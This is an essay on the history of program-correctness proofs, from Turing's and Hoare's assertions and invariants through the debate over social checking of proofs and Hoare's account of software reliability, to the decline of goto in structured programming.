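# How program-proof research shaped everyday programming, and whether alignment theory could do the same

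## What program proof is and why full proofs stayed rare

A program proof is a mathematical argument that a computer program meets its specification for every permitted input. The specification states precisely what the program must do, but not how. For example, "Given two whole numbers, return the larger" is a specification. The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the results. A correct proof covers every permitted input, while testing covers only the inputs tried, and trying them all is often impractical. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

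Computer scientists worked out how to write such proofs in the late 1960s, but very few working programmers have ever written one. Some habits from that research still spread. Programmers now write down the conditions a piece of code relies on, or let a tool check that it receives the right kind of data, without proving the whole program correct. Whether theory about idealized AI agents could reach engineers in a similar way is an open question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

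### From Turing to Hoare

The idea of proving programs correct is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Checking a large routine* (1949), a talk at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Turing asked how anyone could make sure that a routine is right. His answer, reproduced in Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021), starts with a sum. To check that 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104, you have to work through the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. But if whoever did the sum also writes down each column's total, you can check the columns separately and in any order.

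Turing wanted programmers to offer the same help. They would write assertions, which are conditions that should be true whenever execution reaches a given point in the program, and a checker could then verify each one separately. His example computed the factorial of n (1 × 2 × … × n) using only addition, with one loop inside another. He also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops, to show that the program finishes.

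Bowen, in *Tony Hoare*, knows of no influence from the talk and describes the American computer scientist Robert Floyd as having rediscovered similar ideas. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition, or assertion, to each arrow of a program's flowchart. He also set a condition for each command, which ensures that if the assertion before the command is true, the one after it will be true as well. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty years of Hoare's logic* that in practice the programmer needs only one assertion at the start, one at the end and one somewhere in each loop, because the others can be derived with Floyd's rules. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn, though Perlis later co-wrote a famous attack on program proof.

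In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare adapted the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text, giving a small set of axioms and rules for reasoning about a simple language. Apt and Olderog see this as the step that opened up the field, because a proof could now follow the structure of the text, and text can express things that flowcharts handle badly, such as procedures that call themselves.

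### Hoare's rules

The basic statement is now called a Hoare triple:

{P} program {Q}

The notation {P} program {Q} means that if P is true before the program starts, and the program finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Hoare put the braces around the program, but people now put them around the assertions, which lets them insert assertions into the program text. Most of the reasoning in a proof uses three rules.

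```
assignment   {P with t written for x}  x := t  {P}

sequence     from  {P} S1 {R}  and  {R} S2 {Q}
             conclude  {P} S1; S2 {Q}

while loop   from  {P and B} S {P}
             conclude  {P} while B do S {P and not B}
```

An assignment x := t computes t and stores the result in x. Its rule works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. Suppose r ≥ 0 must hold after r := r − y. Whatever is true of r afterwards must have been true of r − y beforehand, so the precondition is r − y ≥ 0. The sequence rule joins two pieces of program when the first one's postcondition is the second one's precondition.

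A while loop tests the condition B, runs the body S if B is true, and repeats until B is false. The P in its rule is the loop invariant. If one pass through the body cannot make P false, then no number of passes can, so when the loop stops, P is still true and B is false. Hoare also needed a bookkeeping rule, which lets a proof assume more than a triple requires or conclude less than it guarantees.

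### Dividing by repeated subtraction

Hoare's own example divides x by y, slowly, by counting how many times y can come out of x:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

At the end q should be the quotient and r the remainder. Take x ≥ 0 as the precondition and use this invariant:

x = q·y + r, and r ≥ 0

The invariant holds when the loop begins, because q is 0 and r is x, which gives x = 0·y + x. To show that each pass preserves it, we can work backwards through the body. For the invariant to hold after q := q + 1, x = (q + 1)·y + r must hold before that assignment. For this to hold after r := r − y, both x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0 must hold before it. The first condition simplifies to x = q·y + r, and the second is the same as y ≤ r. So the body requires exactly the old invariant plus the loop test, and the while rule lets us assume both at the start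 of each pass.

Here is what happens with 17 divided by 5.

| Point in the run | q | r | q·5 + r | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no, so the loop stops |

The value in the fourth column never changes. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and the test y ≤ r has failed, so r < y. Therefore x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y, which is the definition of quotient and remainder. For 17 and 5, that is 17 = 3·5 + 2. The table tests only this pair of numbers, but the argument before it does not depend on the choice of 17 and 5.

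Hoare's formal version takes twelve numbered lines, each one citing an axiom, a lemma or earlier lines, for a program with four assignments and one loop. He called it "excessively tedious" himself. The tedious part is at least mechanical, whereas somebody has to think of the invariant. The condition r ≥ 0 alone also survives every pass, and all it proves is that the remainder is not negative. (Hoare and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra soon began developing programs together with their invariants, which avoids having to guess them afterwards.)

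### When the loop never stops

Nothing in that proof required y to be more than 0. If the program runs on 17 and 0, the test 0 ≤ 17 always succeeds, r stays at 17, and q keeps increasing without end. The invariant remains true, since 17 = q·0 + 17 whatever q is. The triple is also true, because it only covers runs that finish. This weaker property is called partial correctness. Total correctness adds termination, the guarantee that the program finishes.

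We can prove total correctness here by adding y ≥ 1 to the precondition and bringing back Turing's decreasing quantity. Each pass lowers r by at least 1 and the invariant keeps r from going below 0, so there can be at most x passes. Hoare's 1969 rules gave no way to prove termination. He acknowledged the gap and thought that, infinite loops aside, it was probably better to prove that the result is correct if the program finishes, and let the computer give a warning if it ran out of storage or number range. Later versions of the loop rule, such as the one Bowen presents, include the decreasing quantity.

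A proof can overlook the limit on the size of numbers a machine can store. Turing claimed that his routine leaves the factorial in a particular storage line provided the result is less than 2 to the power 40, and remarked that he had ignored this condition, which fails from n = 15 onwards. Hoare was more careful and set out three ways a machine might treat a number that is too large, each with its own axiom, so that anyone relying on one of them in a proof would have to say so.

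### Why so few people wrote them

Hoare predicted that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques arrived, and that they would not be easy even then. His 1969 rules left out arrays, records, files, subroutines, recursion and parallel execution, among other things, and he singled out jumps and pointers as really difficult. These features make up most of a commercial program. He still thought an expensive proof might be worthwhile, because errors were costly and testing, he wrote, often took more than half the time spent on a project.

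In 1979, program proof still wasn't cost-effective. The best evidence comes from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who shared Hoare's support for it. In a letter that *Communications of the ACM* published that November among its *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Maurer offered to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000. He wrote that proof had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", and he granted that his offer was not cost-effective. This is one man's price in 1979 dollars, and he expected later proofs to cost less because they could reuse the groundwork.

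Much of the work came before any proving started. The division program's specification fits on one line, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed to the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They wrote that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and that they change daily or hourly. Maurer similarly found that the information a programmer had to give the proof tool for a machine-language program was normally at least as long as the program.

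It was also unclear how many of a company's software troubles a proof would remove. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical and econometric software, argued in the same batch of letters that the expensive errors were in the specifications, when a program did what was written down but not what its users wanted. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations that spent an average of 48 percent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17 percent of that time, or about 8 percent of all hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40 percent went on enhancements for users. These figures leave out the debugging of new programs, so they don't refute Hoare, who expected savings both there and after release, when he thought errors often cost even more to remove. They do suggest that for software already in use, even a perfect proof would have eliminated only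 a fairly small part of the work.

### The quarrel over social checking

De Millo and colleagues went beyond cost and argued that program proofs could not make anyone more confident in a program, even if somebody paid for them.

They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, which rarely involves writing out a complete formal proof. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague, then circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If it survives, other people restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. This process exposes errors, sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, swapped proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. Opinion shifted toward the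 American result after a third group reached it with a separate proof.

They argued that program proofs get none of this treatment, because the proofs are long and shallow, and even a tiny program can need dozens of pages that no colleague will ever read. A proof can't gain credibility through reuse either, because changing a single line may change a program's behavior completely, and they saw "no reason to believe" that a proof would carry over to the changed version. If a machine produced the proof, programmers would have to take the result on faith. The paper still provokes people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a collection of 46 classic papers, a colleague of Lewis's complained that it overreached.

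The journal printed eleven letters in reply. Most applauded the paper, but two defended proof. Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, compared an unproved program to a conjecture. He argued that if the informal standard of working mathematicians is good enough, as the paper held, the journal should demand an argument of that standard for every program it publishes, whereas it was asking only for test cases. Maurer's letter answered the paper quotation by quotation and made the stronger case on reuse. A program with a main part and n subroutines has n + 1 separate proofs, and a change inside one subroutine leaves the other proofs valid as long as its precondition and postcondition stay the same. In the division example, any faster routine with the same precondition and postcondition can replace the subtraction loop without changing any proof that relies on the result. Maurer conceded that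 some ways of passing data to subroutines made this reasoning doubtful.

He also answered the complaint that nobody reads these proofs by pointing out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet programmers trust compilers. This seems right for proofs that a machine checks. Mathematicians need attentive readers largely because no machine checks their steps, and length and dullness matter much less when one does. De Millo and colleagues had already declared in their paper that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and Maurer agreed for all but the simplest programs. But a tool can still be useful when a person supplies the hard parts. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* divides the work this way, presenting Turing's factorial routine for a proof tool called Why3. The programmer writes the specification, the invariants and the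 decreasing quantities, and the tool handles the step-by-step logic.

A checking tool, however, doesn't help ensure that the specification states what people want. The two sides disagreed less about this than their tone suggests. De Millo and colleagues insisted that the step from what people want to a formal statement of it must be informal. Maurer similarly said that one can prove that a program meets its specification, but that there is no way to prove what users want.

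The three authors conceded little in their response to the letters. Maurer had described puzzling over why an 11-line sorting program terminates, finding the answer a mile down the interstate, and rushing back to tell his colleague. They said this happened because the program was short and interesting, and that nobody would do the same for a report writer in a company's accounting package. If defenders of proof no longer promised perfection and claimed only that it raised confidence or helped to locate errors, the three wanted evidence that it did so as well as ad hoc testing. Neither Lamport nor Maurer had offered a measurement, and Hill's claim that adequate testing can always find the serious bugs rested on his own ten years of experience.

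## Hoare's claim that software became reliable without proof

By the mid-1990s hardly anyone had proved a commercial program correct, yet most programs worked. Tony Hoare, whose 1969 rules had opened up research on program proof, tried to explain this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He gave most of the direct credit to ordinary engineering, but argued that after a lag of about twenty years, engineers had taken many of their basic ideas from the research.

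### The predictions that failed

Hoare wrote that in the 1970s it was reasonable to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, professionally written software reached the customer with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and in principle any one of them could upset the whole system. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would contain between 10,000 and 100,000 errors. Warnings about software in hospital equipment, aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations helped prompt the research on program correctness.

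The expected collapse did not happen. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare reported that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had found several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, of which "only ten or so" were due to software errors. Most of these came from a couple of cases in which software miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients.

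Hoare's figure of "ten or so" deaths looks too low. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes two failures that happened well before he wrote. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses that led to more than five deaths between 1985 and 1987. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers at a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A government investigation blamed a software error. Together that makes at least 34 deaths, about three times Hoare's total. Perhaps he left out Dhahran because it was the missile that killed the soldiers. His broader point still holds, since 34 deaths out of even two thousand is less than 2 percent.

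MacKenzie himself was more cautious. According to a Korean summary (2018) of his study, *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), he considered his data insufficient and found that a design fault was rarely the only cause of a death. Any count therefore depends heavily on who attributes the deaths. For example, a table of software-related deaths in eWeek lists 225 for the 1997 crash of a Korean Air 747 in Guam, because a software problem had impaired a radar that could have prevented it. The National Research Council gives the toll as 200 and reports an incorrectly configured altitude warning system. Including or excluding this one crash changes the total by far more than the number of deaths Hoare counted.

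MacKenzie also pointed out that predictions about computer safety can be self-defeating, since people who believe computers are dangerous may make them safer. If so, the failure of the 1970s predictions doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

### Reviews, tests and spare capacity

Hoare thought management had produced the most dramatic advances. He wrote that by far the largest group of failed projects had begun to fail while people were still working out what the customer needed. Well-run projects therefore held reviews at which the designer had to convince colleagues that the work was sound before each new phase began. If they weren't convinced, the designer reworked it, and management knew immediately how late the delivery would be.

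Most reviewers argued informally, but Hoare thought that assertions and invariants could help them, because bugs are easier to find in a line of reasoning than in a line of code. A line of reasoning depends on at most two earlier lines, which it cites, while a line of code can in principle depend on every other line in the system.

Testing was more puzzling, because Dijkstra had pointed out that it can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hoare explained why passing a few tests should still give people confidence by comparing testing to factory quality control, where a failed test leads the manufacturer to fix the production line as well as the product. Tests of a program likewise check the people and methods that produced it. If a team designs severe tests before writing any code, and the code passes them all the first time, the team's methods are probably sound, which is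 a reason to trust the parts that nobody tested.

He also compared programmers to civil engineers, who try to build a beam at least twice as strong as the worst load requires. As memory and processors became cheaper, programmers could reserve more storage than they needed and check again for errors that another part of the program had already ruled out. Some systems ran "software audits", which checked the system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that such audits had lengthened the average time between crashes of an embedded system from hours to months. Losing the odd record this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but he would not have recommended it for air traffic control.

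These claims are hard to check. Hoare apologized for the lack of formal references and thanked programmers and managers at IBM, Digital and elsewhere for their judgment.

### Bugs that bite and bugs that don't

When a test fails, many programmers correct the error and move on. Hoare compared this to swatting the mosquitoes that bite you instead of draining the swamp. This doesn't work on mosquitoes, but it seems to work on programs, and he suggested that this is because there are two kinds of bugs. Some cause failures immediately, so programmers soon find and remove them. Many more hardly ever cause failures, and people can live with those.

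Even a general-purpose program mostly runs along the same few paths, because its users do similar things every day. Errors on those paths turn up in the first tests or in the customer's early runs. After that, the rate of new error reports drops to a low, almost constant level.

Hoare illustrated this with some arithmetic. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would turn up only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove 100,000 of them, or 20 percent, assuming that no fix introduced a new error. He concluded that after a certain stage both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors alone.

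Hoare's figure of half a million errors is barely consistent with his other figures. A system would need 50 million lines to contain that many errors at ten per thousand lines, or 500 million at one per thousand, but he measured the largest systems in tens of millions of lines. He called the extrapolation crude and listed the two populations among the ideas that researchers should test on real programs.

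He added that the error rate often rises sharply again when a new version comes out, and data on medical devices offer some support for this. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases the defect was introduced during software maintenance.

The biggest gap in Hoare's 1996 account is that it leaves out attackers, who look for rare bugs deliberately. An error that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause damage as soon as someone finds the input that triggers it. In 2007 the National Research Council cited an estimate that an unprotected computer on the internet would be compromised in under four minutes, and another that the Code Red worm alone did $2.75 billion in damage worldwide.

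### What theory contributed

Hoare thought that good management and testing would be useless without a shared understanding of programs, and he credited theory with much of that understanding. His main examples were structured programming, type checking and information hiding. Structured programming means building programs from sequences, choices and loops instead of jumps from one place to another. A type limits the values a variable can hold, and a compiler can check automatically that the program respects those limits. Information hiding keeps the internal data of each part of a program out of reach of the other parts.

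Hoare valued proof as a way to judge programming rules, even if nobody proved anything with them. Programmers who were used to structured code found it easier to understand, but others had once called it unnatural, so taste alone couldn't settle whether it was better. The proof rules gave him an objective reason to prefer it, because a straightforward proof always suffices for a structured program, while jumps require a more complicated technique.

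Part of this claim fits the chronology poorly. Hoare's early example of information hiding is the local variable in Algol 60, a programming language released years before Floyd's and Hoare's papers on proof. Hoare traced the idea to the way logicians handle variables in formulas such as "for every x". So the idea came from logic, and research on program proof later helped explain why it was a good one.

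His practical and theoretical explanations also overlap. He classed bans on jumps and on global variables (which any part of a program can change) as over-engineering, but these bans are close to the structured programming and information hiding that he credited to theory. He also noted that the first trials of rigorously structured systems were up to a hundred times less efficient. Many programmers may have been waiting for faster machines as much as for better ideas.

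### Twenty years behind

Hoare took the gap between research and practice, which many people deplored, as a sign of good health. He reasoned that a company that bets on unfinished research fails if the research fails, and if the research succeeds, competitors that waited can adopt an improved version. So he wanted theorists to stay about twenty years ahead of industry, and practitioners to pick out the promising results and do the hard work of adapting them. He admitted that practitioners were not doing this, partly because many had never studied formal methods, or even computing, at university, so his main remedy was education.

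In *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, the historian Thomas Haigh recalls that when he started computer science at Manchester in 1991, the introductory course taught a specification language called VDM alongside ordinary programming. He came away thinking that specifications might help in working out what a system should do, but he had little use for VDM when he later built databases and websites. He is fairly confident that the course did not revolutionize programming practice.

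If the lag is about twenty years, research finished by 1996 should have reached practice by about 2016. Haigh, writing a few years later, reports that proving programs correct had not become the norm, but that automated model checkers, which search through a system's possible states for errors, were in wide use. Arguing from the lag makes failure hard to recognize, because defenders can always say that an unused result needs more time.

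### How others received the argument

MacKenzie called the puzzle the "Hoare paradox" in *A View from the Sonnenbichl* (2000). As Haigh describes it, efforts to turn programming into an engineering discipline had generally failed, yet most software worked tolerably well and computer control had not killed many people. This is a harder puzzle than Hoare's own, because Hoare thought engineering methods had largely succeeded. Mahr (2002), commenting on MacKenzie's paper, warned against neglecting the commercial side of development and maintenance, which he thought might limit dependability much more than programmers' skills do.

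A blog post that borrows Hoare's title, *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, criticizes him for leaving out the people who operate the systems. The word "operator" appears in his paper only in the phrase "operator error". The National Research Council describes a case that supports the criticism. When a Chicago-area hospital lost access to all its medication records for almost a day, staff kept patients from harm by collecting paper records from the nurses' stations and typing everything in again. But operators can also make things worse. In 2004 a known bug cut off a Californian air traffic control center's voice contact with aircraft after the center ignored an instruction to restart its system every 30 days. The backup failed within a minute, and collision-avoidance equipment on the aircraft prevented any crashes.

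Haigh raises a more general doubt about histories written by participants, which he considers a vital starting point but rarely definitive. He warns that memory is unreliable about figures and causes. Hoare's death count is a good example, and Hoare was also judging the influence of a field he had helped to create. Outsiders have trouble too, because academic papers are easy to find while their influence on working programmers often leaves no accessible trace. When Haigh was revising a general history of computing, he included Hoare and Dijkstra but had not yet found a way to include program verification. But he observes that people stop calling a technique a formal method once it becomes part of a widely used tool, which would hide some of the successes.

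### Origin, adoption and effect

Hoare's claim about theory combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a practice came from proof research, whether programmers adopted it, and whether it reduced errors. Tracing its origin requires papers, design notes and letters from the time. Measuring adoption requires surveys or counts of how often the practice appears in real code. Showing that it reduced errors requires comparing error rates between similar projects that did and didn't use it, or within one project before and after adopting it.

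Hoare's evidence is uneven across the three. For structured programming, he could point to millions of lines written without jumps, and to a theorem by Böhm and Jacopini that helped persuade IBM's managers to adopt it. He gave no error counts to show its effect, only the argument that such programs are easier to reason about. For type checking, he wrote that no programmer on a very large, changing project would want to give it up, which is evidence only of its popularity. A practice can also reduce errors without coming from research on proof. Hoare gave rerunning old tests after every change a large role in his account of reliability, for instance, and never traced it to the theorists.

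## Structured programming and the removal of goto

Hoare counted structured programming, which nearly did away with the goto statement, among the most spectacular successes of theory. A goto makes execution jump to a labeled line elsewhere in the program. Early programmers couldn't do without it. In FORTRAN I, as Leroy shows in his lecture slides, a decision consisted of IF, a number and three labels. Execution jumped to the first, second or third label depending on whether the number was negative, zero or positive.

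### Why jumps make reasoning harder

This program looks for a key in a list of n items. It stores the key's position in result, or 0 if the key isn't there.

```
          i := 1
next:     if i > n then goto missing
          if list[i] = key then goto found
          i := i + 1
          goto next
missing:  result := 0
          goto done
found:    result := i
done:
```

To prove that it works, we can attach an assertion to each label. At `next`, the assertion is that the key is not among the first i − 1 items. Execution can get there from the line above or from the line `goto next`, so we have to check both routes. If it came from the line above, i is 1 and there are no earlier items. If it came from the jump, the program has just found that an item differs from the key and increased i by 1.

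An assertion at a label must be true on every route that leads there, and nothing near the label lists those routes. We can see them all in a nine-line program, but in a long one we have to search the whole text for gotos. Anyone who later adds another goto to that label must make sure the assertion holds at the jump, even though the original programmer may never have written it down.

In a structured program, each part has one way in, at the top, and one way out, at the bottom. Its precondition therefore only has to cover the code that leads into it, and each way of combining parts needs only one proof rule. Hoare's 1969 rules covered sequences and loops, and the rule for choices is just as short:

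```
choice   from  {P and B} S1 {Q}  and  {P and not B} S2 {Q}
         conclude  {P} if B then S1 else S2 {Q}
```

Suppose we want m to be at least as large as both a and b, and we write "if a ≥ b then m := a else m := b". In the first branch we may assume a ≥ b, so setting m to a is enough. In the second we may assume a < b, so setting m to b is enough. The proof has one piece for each piece of the program, in the same order.

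Proofs about programs with jumps need what Hoare called subsidiary deductions. While proving the code that contains a goto, you assume that it is safe to jump to the label whenever the label's assertion holds. You then prove separately that the code after the label justifies this assumption. This takes extra work, but it is possible. Floyd's method handled jumps from the start, because a flowchart shows every route as an arrow.

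### Dijkstra's letter

*Communications of the ACM* published Dijkstra's *A Case against the GO TO Statement* as a letter in March 1968. Dijkstra had noticed for years that programmers who used more gotos were worse programmers, and in the letter he explained why, without mentioning assertions.

Programmers write a text, but the specification applies to the process that happens when a machine runs it. Dijkstra thought that people are good at understanding static relations and rather bad at picturing processes that develop over time. He concluded that programmers should keep the correspondence between the text and the process as simple as possible.

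Suppose you stop a running program and want to bring a second run to the same point. If the program contains only assignments and conditionals, you only need to note a place in the text, which Dijkstra called a "textual index". If the program uses procedures, you need a textual index for each call still in progress, because several places in the program may call the same procedure. For a loop, you also need a "dynamic index", which counts the passes.

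Dijkstra called the values that track a program's progress "independent coordinates" because programmers don't control them. We need them because the meaning of a variable depends on how far the program has got. His example was a program that counts the people in a room by adding 1 to n whenever someone enters. After someone enters but before the program adds 1, n is one less than the number of people in the room.

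In "Go To Statement Considered Harmful", Dijkstra wrote that unrestricted gotos make it "terribly hard" to find a meaningful set of coordinates for describing a program's progress. Counting every action since the program started would identify each moment uniquely. But if the program adds one to n after each person enters a room, it would be extremely complicated to say, in terms of the number of actions, at which moments n is one too low.

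Dijkstra wanted to abolish goto in all higher-level languages, but he didn't insist on a fixed list of replacements. He was open to others, such as clauses for abandoning a computation, as long as programmers could still use coordinates to describe a program's progress. Many people who cited him probably never read that part. Wordyard (2006) quotes his later complaint that they had often read only the title, "Go To Statement Considered Harmful", which he hadn't chosen.

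The idea of avoiding jumps predates Hoare's proof rules. Algol already had structured commands in 1960, and Dijkstra recalled Heinz Zemanek questioning the status of goto at a meeting in 1959. Hoare's rules appeared a year after Dijkstra's letter against goto. The two were closely related, since Dijkstra defended loops by saying that people can reason about them by induction, which is also why a loop invariant works. But proof research mostly gave a precise justification for a style that language designers already preferred.

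### What Böhm and Jacopini proved

Perhaps some programs needed goto. Hoare recalled programmers who took up the challenge of writing networks of jumps too complex for any structured notation to express.

Böhm and Jacopini proved in *Flow Diagrams, Turing Machines, and Languages with only Two Formation Rules* (1966) that every program with gotos has an equivalent that uses only sequences, choices and while loops, and they gave an algorithm for the conversion. The new program may need extra variables to record which part of the original would be running.

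A popular version of the theorem says that a single while loop is enough for any program. The computer scientist David Harel examined this version in *On Folk Theorems* (1980), as an example of a result that circulates without a clear author and that people often credit to Böhm and Jacopini. Their own construction rearranges a flowchart piece by piece and can leave many loops. The single-loop proof is much easier. You number the boxes of the flowchart and keep the number of the next box in a variable, called a program counter. One loop then repeatedly looks up the number and executes that box. (Hoare described the Böhm–Jacopini theorem as showing that an interpreter without jumps can execute any program with jumps, which sounds more like the single-loop version.)

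The search program has a loop with two exits, one for finding the key and one for running out of items. Here is the conversion, with pc as the program counter:

```
pc := 1
while pc ≠ 0 do
    case pc of
    1:  i := 1;  pc := 2
    2:  if i > n then pc := 5 else pc := 3
    3:  if list[i] = key then pc := 6 else pc := 4
    4:  i := i + 1;  pc := 2
    5:  result := 0;  pc := 0
    6:  result := i;  pc := 0
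```

If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the key is 3, pc takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 6 and 0, and the result is 2, which is correct. The program contains no goto, and its loop has one entry and one exit, but it is no clearer than the original because every assignment to pc acts as a jump.

The converted program is no easier to prove correct. Its loop invariant has to state what is true for each value of pc. When pc is 2, the key is not among the first i − 1 items, when pc is 6, list[i] is the key, and so on. These are the old label assertions combined into one long condition. Dijkstra's coordinates are also useless here, because the dynamic index only counts the boxes executed so far, much like the count of actions he had dismissed. He ended his letter by advising against mechanical conversion for this reason.

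### How the theorem helped at IBM

Harlan Mills, an IBM mathematician who later devised the Cleanroom development process, championed structured programming at the company. Around 1970 IBM tried it on an information system for the *New York Times*, along with a new way to organize programming teams.

In Hoare's account, the theorem was the decisive breakthrough. It convinced senior managers that making structured programming company policy would do no harm. It also meant that project managers did not have to show programmers how to rewrite every tangle of jumps brought to them. The managers could tell the programmers to find a way themselves, and "after a while, they always did".

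If Hoare is right, IBM's managers needed only the assurance that a structured version always exists, not the conversion algorithm, which could have produced code as obscure as the loop above. The theorem removed an objection to structured code, whereas the proof rules gave a reason to prefer it. But Hoare was writing about 25 years later and cited no IBM documents, so it's hard to know whether the company would have held back without the theorem.

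### Knuth and Roberts on loops with exits

A structured program always exists, but it may be clumsy. Knuth (1974), in *Structured Programming with go to Statements*, devoted about half the article to eliminating gotos and half to introducing them. One of his examples was a loop that he said he met very often:

```
again:  S
        if B then goto finish
        T
        goto again
finish:
```

Here S might read the next piece of data, B might test whether the data have run out, and T might process the piece just read. A while loop tests its condition at the top, so the programmer has to write S twice, once before the loop and once at the end of its body. If someone later corrects one copy and forgets the other, the program is wrong.

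Knuth also defended using gotos to remove recursion, where a procedure jumps back to its own start instead of calling itself and so avoids the overhead of the call. But he didn't want programmers to chase speed everywhere, and as Durusau points out, his famous warning about premature optimization comes from this article. Dijkstra was less strict than his followers, and Knuth quoted him as worrying that "others are making a religion out of it".

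Wulf opposed goto in *A Case Against the GOTO* but conceded that some uses were good. He argued that these fell into a few cases, and that language designers could provide a specific construct for each. Many later languages did so, with statements that leave a loop or return from a procedure early.

By the mid-1990s, the argument had moved on to whether students should be allowed to use those statements. Roberts, in *Loop Exits and Structured Programming*, said yes, and search was one of his main examples. With an early return it takes three lines:

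```
for i := 1 to n do
    if list[i] = key then return i
return 0
```

Standard Pascal, then the usual teaching language, had no such return. Roberts reported that one leading textbook added a true-or-false variable, `found`, and needed eleven lines. Three others used a shorter loop that worked under the books' own assumptions. When he adapted that loop to lists of any length, it could fail because it examined the first item even if the list was empty.

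He also cited two experiments. In 1980 Henry Shapiro reported that only 7 of 42 students who tried to write the search without an exit from the loop got it right, while everyone who jumped out of a for loop succeeded. But the students seem to have chosen their own approach, and the better programmers may have preferred the jump. Elliot Soloway and colleagues at Yale avoided that problem by assigning one group of students to standard Pascal and another to a version with an exit in the middle of the loop. Both groups had to write a program to average a list of numbers. At every level of experience, students with the exit were more likely to write a correct program, even though they had seen it for only a few minutes.

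An early return adds little to a proof. Each return has to establish the procedure's postcondition, so the search has two places to check. At "return i", list[i] is the key. At "return 0", the loop has compared every item with the key and found no match. A reader can see both routes without leaving the procedure, and Dijkstra's coordinates still describe how far execution has progressed. I therefore think Roberts's rule is consistent with the 1968 letter, although some of his reviewers thought it violated structured programming.

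### Did it reduce errors?

Those experiments compare ways of leaving a loop. The claim that structured programming as a whole reduces errors is harder to test, because teams that adopted it usually changed other habits too.

*Investigating Software Development Approaches* (Reiter, 1978) summarized a student experiment that Reiter and Victor Basili published more fully in 1981. In spring 1976, at the University of Maryland, 19 individuals or teams each wrote a compiler for a small language. Each compiler took about two person-months and was roughly 1,200 lines long. Six individuals and six three-person teams worked however they liked, while seven three-person teams followed a disciplined method.

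The disciplined teams needed fewer computer runs than the other two groups, a finding with only a 0.4 percent risk of error. They also made fewer changes to their program text, and earlier work had found that the number of such changes correlated well with the number of errors. Most of the other results were much weaker. By Reiter's count, 97 of 137 measures showed no difference among the groups, and he accepted some of the other 40 with an error risk of up to 24 percent. At that threshold, about 32 differences would have appeared by chance even if neither team size nor method had mattered.

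Even the strong results provide little evidence about goto. The disciplined method combined structured programming with top-down design, a design language, chief programmers and code reading, so nobody can tell which of the five helped. All three groups also wrote in a structured language.

Vessey and Weber (1984), in *Research on Structured Programming*, reviewed the existing experiments. They found relatively few, and judged the evidence for the theory of structured programming generally "weak". Academics and practitioners had widely accepted it before anyone had good measurements of its effect.

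### What programmers still use goto for

C kept the goto statement, so we can see what programmers do when they have a choice. Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories* (2015), searched about 2.15 million C files from 11,627 projects and found a goto in 11.5 percent of the files. They then read one function from each of 384 randomly chosen files with gotos and found that some functions used goto for more than one purpose.

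| Purpose of the goto | Share of functions | What other languages offer, or C itself |
|---|---|---|
| Handling an error | 80% | Exceptions |
| Cleaning up, such as freeing memory | 40% | A "finally" block |
| Leaving a loop | 10% | An exit that names the loop |
| Making a loop | 9% | C already has while and for |
| Jumping on from code under another goto's label | 6% | Nothing; this is "spaghetti code" |

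The figures have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. They fit Wulf's prediction well, since most of these gotos stand in for constructs that C lacks.

In 62 percent of the functions, several gotos led to the same label, which makes assertions awkward. But a label for cleaning up usually needs only a simple assertion. Suppose a function acquires three resources in turn. The programmer can put the code that releases them at the end, in reverse order, with a label before each step. If the third acquisition fails, execution jumps to the label before the code that releases the second resource, then continues to the release of the first. The assertion at that label is just that the function holds the first two resources. About a quarter of the functions stacked their labels at the end in a similar way.

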